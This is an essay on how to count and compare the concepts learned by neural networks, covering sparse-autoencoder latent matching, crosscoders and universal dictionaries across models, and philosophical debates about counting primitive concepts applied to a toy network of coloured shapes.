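Within one network, researchers often match latents by the angle between their directions. This doesn't work for two separately trained networks, because the axes of their activation spaces don't correspond. Researchers can instead run the same text through both and compare when the latents fire.

*Towards Universality* (2024) used this method on Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The layers of both have 768 dimensions, and each dictionary had 24,576 latents. For every Pythia latent, the researchers recorded its activity on a million tokens and found the Mamba latent whose activity correlated with it most strongly:

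$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}\big(z_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, z_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

A latent counts as shared if $\rho_i$ is high enough. The measure isn't symmetric, since a Pythia latent's best match in Mamba may have a better match elsewhere in Pythia. Paulo and Belrose note that taking the nearest match can also match many latents in one dictionary to the same latent in the other.

The coloured shapes show how much the threshold matters. Suppose that one network's dictionary has the six simple latents, another's has the nine compounds, and all nine pictures are equally common. Each simple latent then has a correlation of 0.5 with every compound that contains it, so every latent in each dictionary has a match in the other at a threshold of 0.5, but none does at 0.7.

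Two latents can also fire together without representing the same concept. If every tennis article in the sample is in French, and every French article is about tennis, a "tennis" latent in one network will perfectly match a "French" latent in the other. More varied text would distinguish them.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity of direction and similarity of activity don't constrain each other, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together even though their directions are perpendicular.

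They also propose an alternative to pairing latents one by one. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its average squared activity, and an algorithm distributes this weight over the latents of the other dictionary so that each unit of weight goes, on average, to as similar a latent as possible. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for "blue" and the other splits it into three equally common parts. Each part has a similarity of only $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58, with the whole, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no match. With just these four latents, the weighted method assigns a third of the "blue" latent's weight to each part, which reflects that the three together cover the same cases. In a full dictionary, the weight of other latents must be distributed too, so the result may be less clean.

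Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries for one network at a time. Their activity-based comparison needs only a record of which latents fire at the same positions in a text, so it could probably extend to two networks.

Any match rate between networks also needs a baseline from within each network, because dictionaries that differ only in their random seed may share nearly all of their latents or fewer than half. A 40 per cent match between two networks could therefore mean that they have nearly everything in common or that they differ considerably, depending on the baseline. The sparsity level also affects the baseline. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches latents across the layers of one model, reports that accurate matching became harder when more than 100 latents were active.

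### Crosscoders

Instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on both networks. Lindsey and others introduced this method, the crosscoder, in 2024. It takes both networks' activations on the same text, and each latent has one activity level but two directions, one for each network. Leaving out the biases, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^{A} = \sum_j z_j\,d_j^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B} = \sum_j z_j\,d_j^{B}$$

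If a latent is useful only for B, training should shrink its direction in A to zero. Lindsey and others therefore classified latents by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{B}\| - \|d_j^{A}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{A}\|,\, \|d_j^{B}\|)}\right)$$

This is 0 if the latent belongs only to A, 1 if it belongs only to B, and 0.5 if the two directions have equal lengths.

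Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and the version of it that Google trained further for conversation. They called a latent "chat-only" if Δ was at least 0.9 and "shared" if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. The crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, which seemed to be concepts that the chat training had introduced. But most of them were artefacts of the sparsity penalty:

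$$\lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^{A}\| + \|d_j^{B}\|\big)$$

This penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways. Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, λ is 0.6, and the reconstruction error is squared. As in the example about scale, the penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2, leaving 0 in the base model and 0.7 in the chat model. Δ should be 0.85, but the crosscoder gives 1, so the feature is classed as chat-only although the base model has it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

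In what Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate latent for each model, so the concept appears in the results as two exclusive ones. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1). A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together incur the same total, λ + λ, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. The researchers found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

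To detect both problems, they took each chat-only latent's contribution in the chat model and calculated the multiple of it that best fit the base model's activations, then divided this by the multiple that best fit the chat model's. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A high ratio in the reconstructed part suggests decoupling, and a high ratio in the missed part suggests shrinkage. They counted a latent as truly specific to the chat model if the ratio was below 0.5 for the reconstructed part and below 0.2 for the missed part.

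To fix this, they replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest latents, 100 per input on average. This rule doesn't penalize the length of a direction, and a split concept uses two of the 100 places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed both tests.

They also checked whether these latents matter for behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the new crosscoder into two halves by Δ. Early in responses, the higher half closed about 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the lower half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, a higher Δ didn't make a latent more useful. This is strong evidence that the fix works for these two models. However, the test can't distinguish a concept that chat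 training created from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

### Comparing unrelated models

For networks from different families, crosscoders seem to make the opposite error and find too many shared latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its components. The crosscoder classified 18,940 latents as shared and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts. Except in a group that the researchers had designated as shared, a "shared" latent's directions in the two models often had a cosine similarity near zero and were sometimes exactly opposite.

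The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. They may be right, but if the models started from different random weights, we would expect unrelated directions even for a concept that both represent. The count also depends on the cut-offs. The researchers called a latent shared if Δ was between 0.3 and 0.7, so some of their shared latents would fall outside Minder and colleagues' narrower range.

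Training also favors shared latents over exclusive ones, because a latent that helps reconstruct both networks lowers the loss more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tries to correct for this by reserving some latents for each model. A latent reserved for Llama can't help reconstruct Qwen. On synthetic data with 102 exclusive concepts, this version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

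They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 131,072 latents, 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, and reserved shares of up to 5 per cent. One latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one reserved for Llama controlled assertions of American exceptionalism. To test whether such latents were exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. Both latents got the highest exclusivity score because neither translated direction had a similar effect in the other model.

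Jiralerspong and Bricken set the number of exclusive latents in advance, so it isn't a finding. Their choice didn't improve the fit to the data, as the version with reserved latents and the ordinary crosscoder both explained 81.7 per cent of the variance. They report that most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Versions with 1 or 3 per cent reserved missed some of the narrower political latents, and even at 5 per cent, the latent for American exceptionalism didn't appear with every random seed.

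They warn that a latent can be exclusive to one model even when the other model has the concept. Llama can have information about the Communist Party's positions without having a direction that makes it adopt them. Counting exclusive latents as concepts that the other model lacks would confuse having information about something with having a particular way of representing it.

### One dictionary for several models

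In a universal SAE, each network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one list of latents. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6,144 latents on the final layers of three vision models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. At each training step, they encoded a batch of images with one randomly chosen model's encoder and reconstructed the activations of all three models from the result.

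They measured how evenly each latent's firing was spread over the three models, using an entropy that is 1 if all three fire it equally often and 0 if only one does. More than 1,000 latents were at or near 1. Another group clustered around 0.6, close to the 0.63 expected if two models fire a latent equally often and the third never does. Very few were below 0.2.

Models can fire a latent equally often but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often all three models fired a latent on the same part of an image. For roughly the 100 most important latents, these shared firings made up 50 to 80 per cent of any one model's firings. Over a larger set, the average was about 27 per cent for DinoV2 and 33 to 34 per cent for the other two. A few latents fired only for DinoV2, and several of these responded to perspective and depth.

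The universal dictionary includes latents that have no match in SAEs trained separately on each model. Only 38 per cent of the universal latents had a match in ViT's separate SAE, 26 per cent in DinoV2's and 23 per cent in SigLIP's, even with a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5. The match rates don't show whether the unmatched latents are shared concepts that the separate SAEs missed or combinations that joint training favoured because they helped to reconstruct all three models' activations.

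Ognev and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, which split the same text into different tokens. They grouped the tokens of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 into stretches that covered the same text, and trained one shared dictionary with 128 active latents. For half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determined which latents were active for all four, so that each model could later use the dictionary alone. The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for four separate SAEs.

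Given the same text, the four models independently selected about 59 of the same 128 latents on average. For a typical latent, activity levels in two models had a correlation of about 0.79, 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards.

They also trained earlier kinds of joint dictionary on the same data. In the new dictionary, all four models used most latents about equally, but in the earlier kinds, most latents were used much more by one model than by another. The models and the text were the same, so the number of shared latents depended on how the dictionary was trained.

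Some of the agreement must come from the training, which directly rewards it. Ognev and colleagues addressed this by freezing the dictionary and fitting a new encoder and decoder for a model that wasn't used to train it. When each of the original four models was held out in turn, the frozen dictionary explained 97 to 98 per cent as much variance as a separate SAE. For Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another developer, it did slightly better than a separate SAE. This is good evidence that one set of latents can describe all of these models. It doesn't show that the models use those latents, because the new encoder and decoder were trained to fit the dictionary.

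The evidence about meaning and use is more mixed. Verbal descriptions of latents transferred well between models, but only about 17 per cent were clear enough to test. Scores for the latents' effects on output correlated at only 0.48 between models, so two models may recognise the same thing but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues also found two latents for the word "United", and say that counting latents overstates the number of concepts.

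### Are networks converging on the same representation?

Counts might be easier to compare if all capable networks ended up with the same concepts. Huh and others (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from images or text. Koepke and others (2026) re-examined the claim at a larger scale, and the extent of the convergence is disputed.

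The shared dictionaries offer some support for convergence. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, translated it with the shared part of their crosscoder, and found that it made Qwen flatter its users in much the same way. They had found the direction without using the crosscoder, so the result wasn't just due to how they trained the crosscoder. But language models learn from much of the same web text, so their representations may be similar because of the data more than because of a general tendency to converge. The moderate agreement about effects on output also suggests that convergence is far from complete.

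Even complete convergence wouldn't give us a common inventory of concepts. Studies of convergence usually compare whole representations, for example by checking whether two networks place the same inputs close together. If two networks are exact copies of the additive network of coloured shapes, their similarity is perfect, but the six simple concepts and the nine compounds still describe both equally well. The comparison can't show whether to count six or nine concepts, because it doesn't divide the activations into concepts.

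Conversely, two networks can have the same concepts but different nearest neighbours. Suppose that both networks represent the six simple concepts along perpendicular directions, but one represents colour ten times as strongly as form and the other does the opposite. The nearest neighbours of a red square are the other red shapes in the first network and the other squares in the second. The two networks share no nearest neighbours for any picture, so a comparison of neighbours would give a similarity of zero.

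One network could also have a million more rare concepts than another with hardly any effect on a measure of overall similarity.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of two networks' counts should hold several things fixed and report enough for readers to see how the result depends on the rest:

- Both dictionaries should learn from the same text, with the tokens lined up, and the text should cover what each network is good at.
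- The layers should be at comparable depths, ideally at several depths, and the activations should be on the same scale.
- Researchers should report whole curves of reconstruction error against dictionary size and sparsity level, along with the effect of the reconstruction on each network's predictions.
- They should repeat the training with several random seeds for each network, so that readers can compare agreement between networks with agreement within one.
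- They should give the share of latents that match, in both directions, and state the threshold.

The main comparisons meet some of these requirements.

| Comparison | Text and layers | Size and sparsity | Rule for a shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Same text, middle layer of both | 100 active on average | Relative length of directions, plus two tests for artefacts |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | Same images, final layers | 6,144 latents | Equal firing rates and firing together |
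| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Same text with tokens lined up, middle layers | 131,072 latents, 200 active | Not in a reserved group, whose size is set in advance |
| Ognev and colleagues | Same text with tokens lined up, about 85% of the way through | 128 active, with variations around one setting | Same selections, correlated activity and transferable descriptions |

Ognev and colleagues come closest. They used several models and methods on the same data, measured the effect on predictions, and trained their dictionary with three seeds. The share of variance it explained differed by at most 0.003 between seeds, but dictionaries with similar accuracy don't necessarily contain the same latents. They varied dictionary size and sparsity only around one setting, and got different results with a middle layer.

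None of the four main comparisons is built around full curves of error against size and sparsity, so none can show whether the ranking of two networks would reverse at a different target, as it did for networks A and B. Even with full curves, researchers couldn't rank networks by the total size of a joint dictionary, because the networks all share the same list of latents. The strongest evidence that one network has more features would be that, with separate dictionaries, it needed more latents at every level of error and sparsity, by a margin larger than the variation between seeds. If the curves crossed, researchers would have to report both and leave the networks unranked.

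## Do philosophers' ways of counting primitive concepts carry over to networks?

Philosophers have long argued about how to count a theory's basic concepts and whether fewer is better. Their results suggest that the number alone means little, because logic lets us combine many concepts into one. They also suggest that when we can define each of two lists of concepts from the other, logic alone gives no reason to call either list basic.

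Counting concepts is more promising in networks than in written theories, because a limit on the number of active latents restricts repackaging, and experiments can show which of two equivalent lists of concepts a network uses. The philosophers cited here write about metaphysics and logic, so applying their work to coloured shapes and sparse autoencoders is an extrapolation.

### What a theory posits and the concepts it uses

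In 1951, Quine distinguished a theory's ontology, the things that must exist if the theory is true, from its ideology, the concepts needed to state it. If a theory includes the sentence "Jupiter is heavier than Mars", its ontology includes two planets and its ideology includes "heavier than". In *Are all primitives created equal?*, Miller quotes Quine's question about a theory's ideology, "what ideas can be expressed in it?" Later philosophers usually count only a theory's primitives, the concepts it leaves undefined. Miller points out that every theory needs some primitives, because otherwise its definitions would never end, and that the theory's builder chooses them.

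Parsimony is the preference for fewer commitments. Miller lists four versions, which Cowling distinguished in 2013. The last column of the table treats a network's representation of the coloured shapes as if it were a theory about the pictures.

| What to minimise | Example of a saving | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entities | One murderer instead of two | 1 in each picture |
| Kinds of entity | Particles but no composite objects | 1, coloured shapes |
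| Number of primitive concepts | "Part" without "overlaps" | 6 or 9 |
| Kinds of primitive concept | No concepts of possibility or necessity | 2 for the six-item list, colour and form |

We also have to specify whose concepts we are counting. In a researcher's theory of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, the 12 million live latents of the largest dictionary are entities of a single kind, and the theory needs only a few concepts, such as "direction" and "activity". If we instead treat the latents as Sonnet's own concepts for describing text, the same dictionary has an ideology of 12 million concepts.

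Reducing a theory's ideology can also enlarge its ontology. David Lewis argued that other possible worlds exist, partly because he could then define "possibly" as "in some world" instead of leaving it primitive. In *Ideological Innocence*, Rubio doubts that this simplifies the ideology, because a language that describes worlds directly can express more than a language that has only "possibly" and "necessarily".

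### Part and overlap

The usual test case for counting primitives is a pair of concepts that we can define from each other. Two roads overlap at a crossroads because a patch of tarmac is part of both. If P(x,y) means that x is part of y, and O(x,y) means that x overlaps y, then

$$O(x,y) \leftrightarrow \exists z\,\big(P(z,x) \wedge P(z,y)\big)$$

$$P(x,y) \leftrightarrow \forall z\,\big(O(z,x) \rightarrow O(z,y)\big)$$

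The first line defines overlap as having a common part. The second, which relies on the standard axioms about parts, defines x as a part of y when everything that overlaps x also overlaps y. A theory that takes both concepts as primitive can therefore express no more than a theory that takes only one.

Rubio considers three criteria that might rank these theories:

- **Counting.** The theory with fewer primitives is more parsimonious, so one primitive beats two.
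- **Mere deletion.** Removing a primitive makes a theory more parsimonious. This gives the same result here, but it can't compare two lists unless one contains the other.
- **Counting kinds.** The theory with fewer kinds of primitive is more parsimonious. "Part" and "overlaps" plausibly belong to one kind, so the theories tie.

*Against Parthood* (Sider 2013) defends deletion with an example from physics. Newton's laws of motion don't need the notion of staying at the same absolute position, so we can delete it from the theory of space and time without losing any predictions. Sider takes this as a reason to prefer the theory without it. Deleting "overlaps" while keeping "part" is different because the remaining theory can still describe every case of overlap, whereas the theory without absolute position can no longer describe absolute rest.

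Finocchiaro (2020), in *A Puzzle About Parsimony*, says that choosing between "part" and "overlaps" is hard to justify. Counting kinds of concepts avoids that choice, but it requires a rule for sorting concepts into kinds. Finocchiaro sorts them by topic, so that all colour words belong to one kind. Brenner, in *Mereology and Ideology*, objects that Cowling gives no list of shared traits that would settle which concepts belong to the same kind. He also argues that some primitives are more complex than others, so a simple count of either primitives or their kinds would be too crude.

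### Packing two concepts into one

Counting has a worse problem than ties. Suppose there are at least two things in the world, and we have two concepts, P ("is red") and Q ("is round"). We can pack them into a single three-place predicate:

$$R(x,y,z) \leftrightarrow (y = z \wedge Px) \vee (y \neq z \wedge Qx)$$

Here y and z act only as a switch. If they are the same thing, R tells us whether x is red, and if they are different, R tells us whether x is round. We can recover both concepts from R:

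$$Px \leftrightarrow R(x,x,x), \qquad Qx \leftrightarrow \exists y\,\exists z\,\big(y \neq z \wedge R(x,y,z)\big)$$

The number of primitives has fallen from two to one, but we can still express exactly what we could before. The definition of Q needs two different things, so the trick fails in a world that contains only one thing.

The same method works for longer lists. If the world contains the nine pictures of coloured shapes, we can fill four extra places in 15 patterns of sameness and difference (all the same, all different, only the first two the same, and so on). Each pattern can select a different concept, so one five-place predicate can encode the six simple concepts and another the nine compounds, and each list would then have one primitive.

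We can even avoid the extra places if the theory's universe contains suitable pairs. Quine (1954) showed in *Reduction to a dyadic predicate* how to translate any interpreted theory in standard logic into one whose only primitive is a two-place predicate, as Cobham (1956) explains in *Reduction to a symmetric predicate*. The translation enlarges the universe to include the pair {x, y} for any two members x and y. Cobham showed that under somewhat stricter assumptions about pairs, the predicate can also be symmetric, like "is next to". *On reduction to a symmetric relation* extends an earlier result for natural numbers by defining infinitely many classes and relations from one symmetric two-place relation.

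Quine's enlarged universe shows that reducing a theory's ideology can increase its ontology. But the reduction to R needed no new entities, so counting entities as well wouldn't prevent packing in general. Sider calls just counting predicates "too crude" because a packed predicate is intuitively very complex, even though it counts as only one.

### Goodman's weighted measure

Nelson Goodman tried to measure that complexity. According to *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity* (Suppes, 1956), Goodman gives every predicate a positive value and adds these up to get the value of a list. A one-place predicate has a value of 1. The value of a predicate with more places depends on its logical properties, and greater symmetry lowers it.

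In *New notes on simplicity*, Goodman (1952) also requires us to unpack some predicates before valuing them. He replaces a two-place predicate that can relate a thing to itself, such as "admires", with a one-place predicate ("admires himself or herself") and a two-place predicate that applies only to different things ("admires someone else"). More generally, he replaces every primitive with the simplest adequate set of predicates that apply only to different things. For R, this set would presumably be P and Q again, so packing them into R wouldn't reduce the total.

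Goodman's measure improves on counting, but it can give interchangeable lists different values. Suppes compares a list containing only an ordering relation, such as "at least as tall as", with a list that adds a relation definable from it, such as "the same height as". Goodman's measure gives the longer list a higher value, although both lists can express the same things. Suppes also cites a theorem by Tarski about reducing a wide class of lists to a single two-place predicate. He concludes that there is no limit to how much the values of two interchangeable lists can differ.

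Suppes thinks Goodman failed to separate the question of how simple a structure is from the question of which list of primitives describes it most simply. A measure of the structure's simplicity should give all adequate lists the same value, as two measures proposed by Kemeny do. For the coloured shapes, Goodman's sum is 6 for the simple concepts and 9 for the compounds. A measure like Kemeny's should give both lists the same value if we include the rule that every picture has exactly one colour and one form.

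Scott (1996) describes a later measure, by Richmond, in which a theory is simple if small subsets of its models have only a few distinct structures. Unlike Goodman's measure, Richmond's ranks order relations in an intuitively satisfactory way. But it probably wouldn't separate our lists either, because both lists can describe the same differences between pictures.

*A complexity measure for intuitive theories* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2007) reports two behavioural experiments in which a theory's length in a logical language accounted for how complex people found it better than Nelson Goodman's measure did. (The co-author is Noah Goodman.) This is evidence about how people judge theories, and it doesn't show which concepts a network uses.

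### When extra concepts cost nothing

Rubio's own criterion is that two ideologies are equally parsimonious if they are expressively equivalent. This means that we can translate every sentence of either language into a sentence of the other that is true in the same models, which are the possible situations that the comparison allows. "Part" alone and "part" plus "overlaps" pass this test, so adding "overlaps" does not make the ideology less parsimonious.

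His argument, which he calls the argument from accuracy, assumes that parsimony is supposed to help us find true theories. It runs as follows:

1. Logically equivalent theories are equally likely to be true, because they are true in exactly the same situations.
2. If we value parsimony only as a guide to truth, we shouldn't prefer either of two equally likely theories because of it.
3. If two ideologies are expressively equivalent, we can translate any theory stated with one into a logically equivalent theory stated with the other.
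4. A criterion that ranks one of these ideologies above the other would therefore favour one of two equally likely theories, so it can't be a guide to truth.

This rules out counting and deletion, because both rank "part" alone above "part" plus "overlaps". Rubio also uses it against counting kinds. His example is intuitionistic logic, which treats a statement as true only if we can construct a proof of it. Gödel translated this logic into a language that adds an operator for "it is provable that", and Rubio says the operator introduces a new kind of concept without making equivalent theories less likely. This example is less convincing than the one about parts, because Rubio doesn't define a kind of concept precisely and has to assume that all the ordinary connectives are of the same kind.

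Rubio reports that Goodman had already rejected measuring simplicity by expressive power, on the grounds that it would give us no reason to define anything. Modal logic needs only "necessarily", "if" and "not", from which we can define "possibly", "and" and "or". If extra primitives don't make a theory less simple, we might as well leave all six undefined. Rubio accepts this consequence. A short list of primitives can make proofs easier or reveal which languages are equivalent, but he thinks these practical benefits don't make a theory more likely to be true.

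His reply seems right for descriptions that people write. An extra word can also be useful without adding expressive power. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) point out that English adopted "Schadenfreude" although it could already express the idea as "glee at another's misfortune". A "blue square" latent is useful in the same way.

### Green, grue and twisted colours

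Sider thinks some concepts are better than others even when we can define each from the other. Rubio illustrates Sider's view with Goodman's invented colour "grue". In Rubio's version, something is grue if it is green and we observe it before 1 January 2028, or if it is blue and we don't observe it before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Given the date, we can define green and blue from grue and bleen just as easily as the reverse. Sider still holds that a description in terms of green and blue is better, because those concepts correspond better to the world's structure.

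Rubio agrees that some concepts may fit the world better than others, and that it is good to know which ones do. But he denies that this makes a description in terms of green and blue more accurate. He thinks that description is easier for us because we already think in those terms, and that people who naturally thought in terms of grue and bleen would be right to prefer their own.

We can construct similar concepts for the coloured shapes. Let A, B and C be three "twisted colours" that depend on a picture's form.

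| Twisted colour | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | green | blue |
| B | green | blue | red |
| C | blue | red | green |

Twisted colour and form together identify every picture, so A, B, C and the three forms are also a list of six simple concepts. In ordinary logic, we can define these six from the usual six and vice versa. So neither Rubio's rule nor counting gives a reason to prefer one list over the other.

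The additive network's activations distinguish ordinary colours from twisted ones. The step from red to green is the same for every form, but the step from twisted colour A to twisted colour B depends on the form, since it turns a red circle green, a green square blue and a blue triangle red. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each twisted colour and each form, and each latent always fires at the same strength. The best such dictionary reconstructs the differences between forms perfectly but none of the differences between colours, because each twisted colour includes red, green and blue equally often and so has the same average direction.

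The answer to this version of the question about grue doesn't depend on which concepts people find convenient. If a network stored twisted colour and form separately, the usual colours would fail in the same way. We also don't need to know which colours fit the world best, because a network could represent the world in a strange way. But we still can't tell from the activations whether to count the usual six concepts or the nine compounds.

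Sider's support for lean ideology doesn't transfer to networks as easily. He restricts his principle to theories about the fundamental nature of the world and says lean ideology is far less clearly a guide to truth in biology or economics. A theory of what a language model represents isn't fundamental in his sense either.

### Does positing fewer kinds of thing require fewer predicates?

Many philosophers want theories with fewer kinds of entity but accept any number of primitive concepts, as long as the concepts belong to few kinds. Finocchiaro argues that this combination is unstable. He starts from Quine's view that a theory posits whatever its variables must range over for the theory to be true.

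Some philosophers believe in particles but not in composite objects such as tables. They can't accept the sentence "some composite objects are larger than others", because it contains a predicate that applies to composite objects. They have to replace it with a sentence about particles "arranged composite-object-wise". To stop positing a kind of entity, they must therefore stop using the predicate for that kind. Finocchiaro concludes that anyone who wants fewer kinds of entity is already committed to minimising the predicates that commit a theory to kinds of entity.

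Finocchiaro discusses three responses:

- **Change the test for what a theory posits.** We could say instead that a theory posits whatever makes its sentences true. The particles might make the sentence about composite objects true, so we could keep the predicate without positing the objects.
- **Treat these predicates as special.** We could give each predicate for a kind of entity its own kind, or say that reducing predicates matters in some cases but not others. Finocchiaro thinks both options need a better account of how predicates correspond to the world.
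- **Accept the conclusion.** We could give the number of primitives more weight, even though we would sometimes have to choose between concepts such as "part" and "overlaps" without knowing how.

He prefers the last response. I think the argument shows less than that. It links a kind of entity to the predicate for that kind, but "part" and "overlaps" can both apply to the same objects. The philosophers in his example also don't end up with fewer predicates, because they replace "composite object" with "arranged composite-object-wise" and need more complicated ways to talk about groups of particles.

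The link may still be useful for networks. For example, a network might track coloured shapes as they move behind screens. If it treats shapes and screens as different kinds of thing, it must have some way to tell them apart, so a count of its concepts should include at least one that distinguishes them.

### Comparing the two dictionaries

The six-item and nine-item dictionaries both reconstruct the additive network's activations exactly, so they resemble two vocabularies, each definable in terms of the other. The table applies each criterion to both dictionaries.

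| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of primitives | 6 is fewer than 9, but packing reduces both to 1 |
| Mere deletion | No ranking, since neither list contains the other |
| Kinds of primitive | 2 for the simple concepts; 1 or 2 for the compounds |
| Goodman's weights | 6 for the simple concepts and 9 for the compounds |
| Expressive power | Equal, if every picture has one of the three colours and one of the three forms |

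Deletion can still simplify a dictionary that contains all fifteen items. We can remove either the nine compounds or the six simple concepts and still describe every picture. Both shorter lists are more parsimonious than the full list by this criterion, but we can't use it to choose between them.

The result for expressive power depends on which pictures we allow. If we include hexagons, the simple concepts can distinguish a blue hexagon from a red one, but the compounds can't, because neither picture is a circle, square or triangle. The simple concepts can still express everything the compounds can, so the language of compounds is now weaker. Rubio also holds that a weaker language is never less parsimonious than a stronger one. By this rule, the nine compounds are no less parsimonious than the six simple concepts, although there are more of them.

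The result of applying Rubio's criterion also depends on which definitions we allow. If we allow only exact linear readouts of the latents' activities, the nine-item language is stronger, because it can pick out many more sets of pictures.

Real dictionaries rarely satisfy the conditions for equivalence, because they reconstruct activations only approximately. If each of two dictionaries loses information that the other keeps, neither dictionary's language is equivalent to the other's or to part of it, and Rubio's criterion gives no result. Two dictionaries with equal reconstruction error may still not be equivalent, because their errors can fall on different inputs.

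### How a sparsity limit blocks packing

Packing is easy in logic because we can recover the original concepts with a complicated definition. But a dictionary has to reconstruct activations by adding directions, and it may also be limited in how many latents it can use on each input.

The layer in the earlier example has 4,096 dimensions and a million features, of which 64 are active on any input. Without a sparsity limit, 4,097 latents can reconstruct every possible activation exactly: one for each axis and one that points in the negative direction along all of them. This is similar to packing, since it replaces a million items with 4,097. But a typical input requires 4,096 active latents, far more than a limit of 64 allows. If the conditions of Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem hold, every exact dictionary with fewer than a million latents needs at least 128 active latents on some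 input.

Counting active latents therefore lets us measure the hidden complexity that Sider found elusive in packed predicates. For the coloured shapes, a limit of two active latents also excludes the dictionary with a default and four changes, because a blue square needs three latents: the default, a change of colour and a change of form.

However, a sparsity limit prevents only packing that uses more latents on each input. A dictionary can still add compounds, since the nine-item dictionary uses just one latent per picture. A limit can make the minimum number of latents meaningful, but that doesn't show that the network represents its input with those latents.

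### Which list the network computes with

Rubio considers an objection to his argument that is directly relevant to networks. Suppose every theory had to include an axiom listing its primitives. A theory whose only primitive is "part" would then no longer be equivalent to one with both "part" and "overlaps", because the two would make different claims about what is primitive. Rubio replies that a theory doesn't usually need such an axiom, any more than it needs one stating how many characters it contains, though he accepts that adding the axiom would make a theory's claims stronger.

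For a network, we have a good reason to add it, because being able to reconstruct the activations from six directions doesn't mean that the network computes with those directions. The nine compounds can reconstruct the activations too, but the network might compute with only one of the two lists. We can test this by experiment, whereas it is much less clear how we could find out whether "part" or "overlaps" is basic to the world.

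We can test how the network stores the pictures by taking the vector that changes a red circle into a blue circle and adding it to the activations for a red square. In the additive network, the result equals the activations for a blue square. If the nine compounds have unrelated directions, the result is a mixture of three of them and matches none of the nine pictures.

But this test doesn't show how later layers use what the network stores. A later layer could still have nine separate detectors, and its "blue square" detector would work normally after the edit. To check, we could disable the part of that layer that helps the network recognise blue squares. If this also affects recognition of blue circles and blue triangles, the layer probably shares a mechanism for "blue". If it affects only blue squares, separate detectors are more likely. A network could also share a mechanism for some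 combinations and use separate detectors for others, which might give mixed results.

Sider's deletion criterion can help here if we first specify what we want to explain. If experiments confirm that a network's answers depend only on "blue", we can delete the other five simple concepts from our account of its later computation without losing any predictions about its answers. Deleting them reduces expressive power, so Rubio's rule allows us to count it as a simplification.

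### The smallest defining vocabulary

Even if we can work out how many primitives a vocabulary needs, we may not be able to tell which ones they are. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found this when they asked how many words in an English dictionary someone must already know to learn all the others from their definitions.

They drew an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. The arrows form a circle when words are defined in terms of each other, as "part" and "overlaps" are. A reader who knows none of the words in a circle can't learn them from their definitions, so she must already know at least one word in every circle. She can then learn all the remaining words by looking them up in a suitable order.

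Most words don't need to be in the starting vocabulary. The researchers repeatedly removed words that no remaining definition used. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) had introduced this procedure with a small example, in which removing words such as "fruit", "red" and "yellow" makes it possible to remove "color" and "eatable". The words that remain are called the kernel. Each dictionary has exactly one kernel, and it contains every smallest set of words from which a reader can learn the rest.

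In the four dictionaries that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues studied, the kernel contained between 7 and 12 per cent of the words, and the smallest sufficient sets contained only about 1 per cent. That would be about 700 of the 69,223 words in the Longman dictionary. Its editors meant to write every definition with a vocabulary of 2,000 words, but the researchers found that they hadn't kept to it.

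A dictionary's smallest sets all have the same number of words, but there are a huge number of them. For example, suppose a dictionary contains 500 separate pairs of words and defines each word only by its partner, such as "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big". A reader must know one word from each pair, so the smallest sets all have 500 words. But she can choose either word in every pair, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

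The fixed size also depends on the definitions, so dictionaries that define words differently can need starting vocabularies of different sizes. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified the definitions by ignoring grammar and using only the first meaning of each word. Their result therefore applies to these simplified dictionaries and doesn't give the number of primitive concepts in English or in the human mind.

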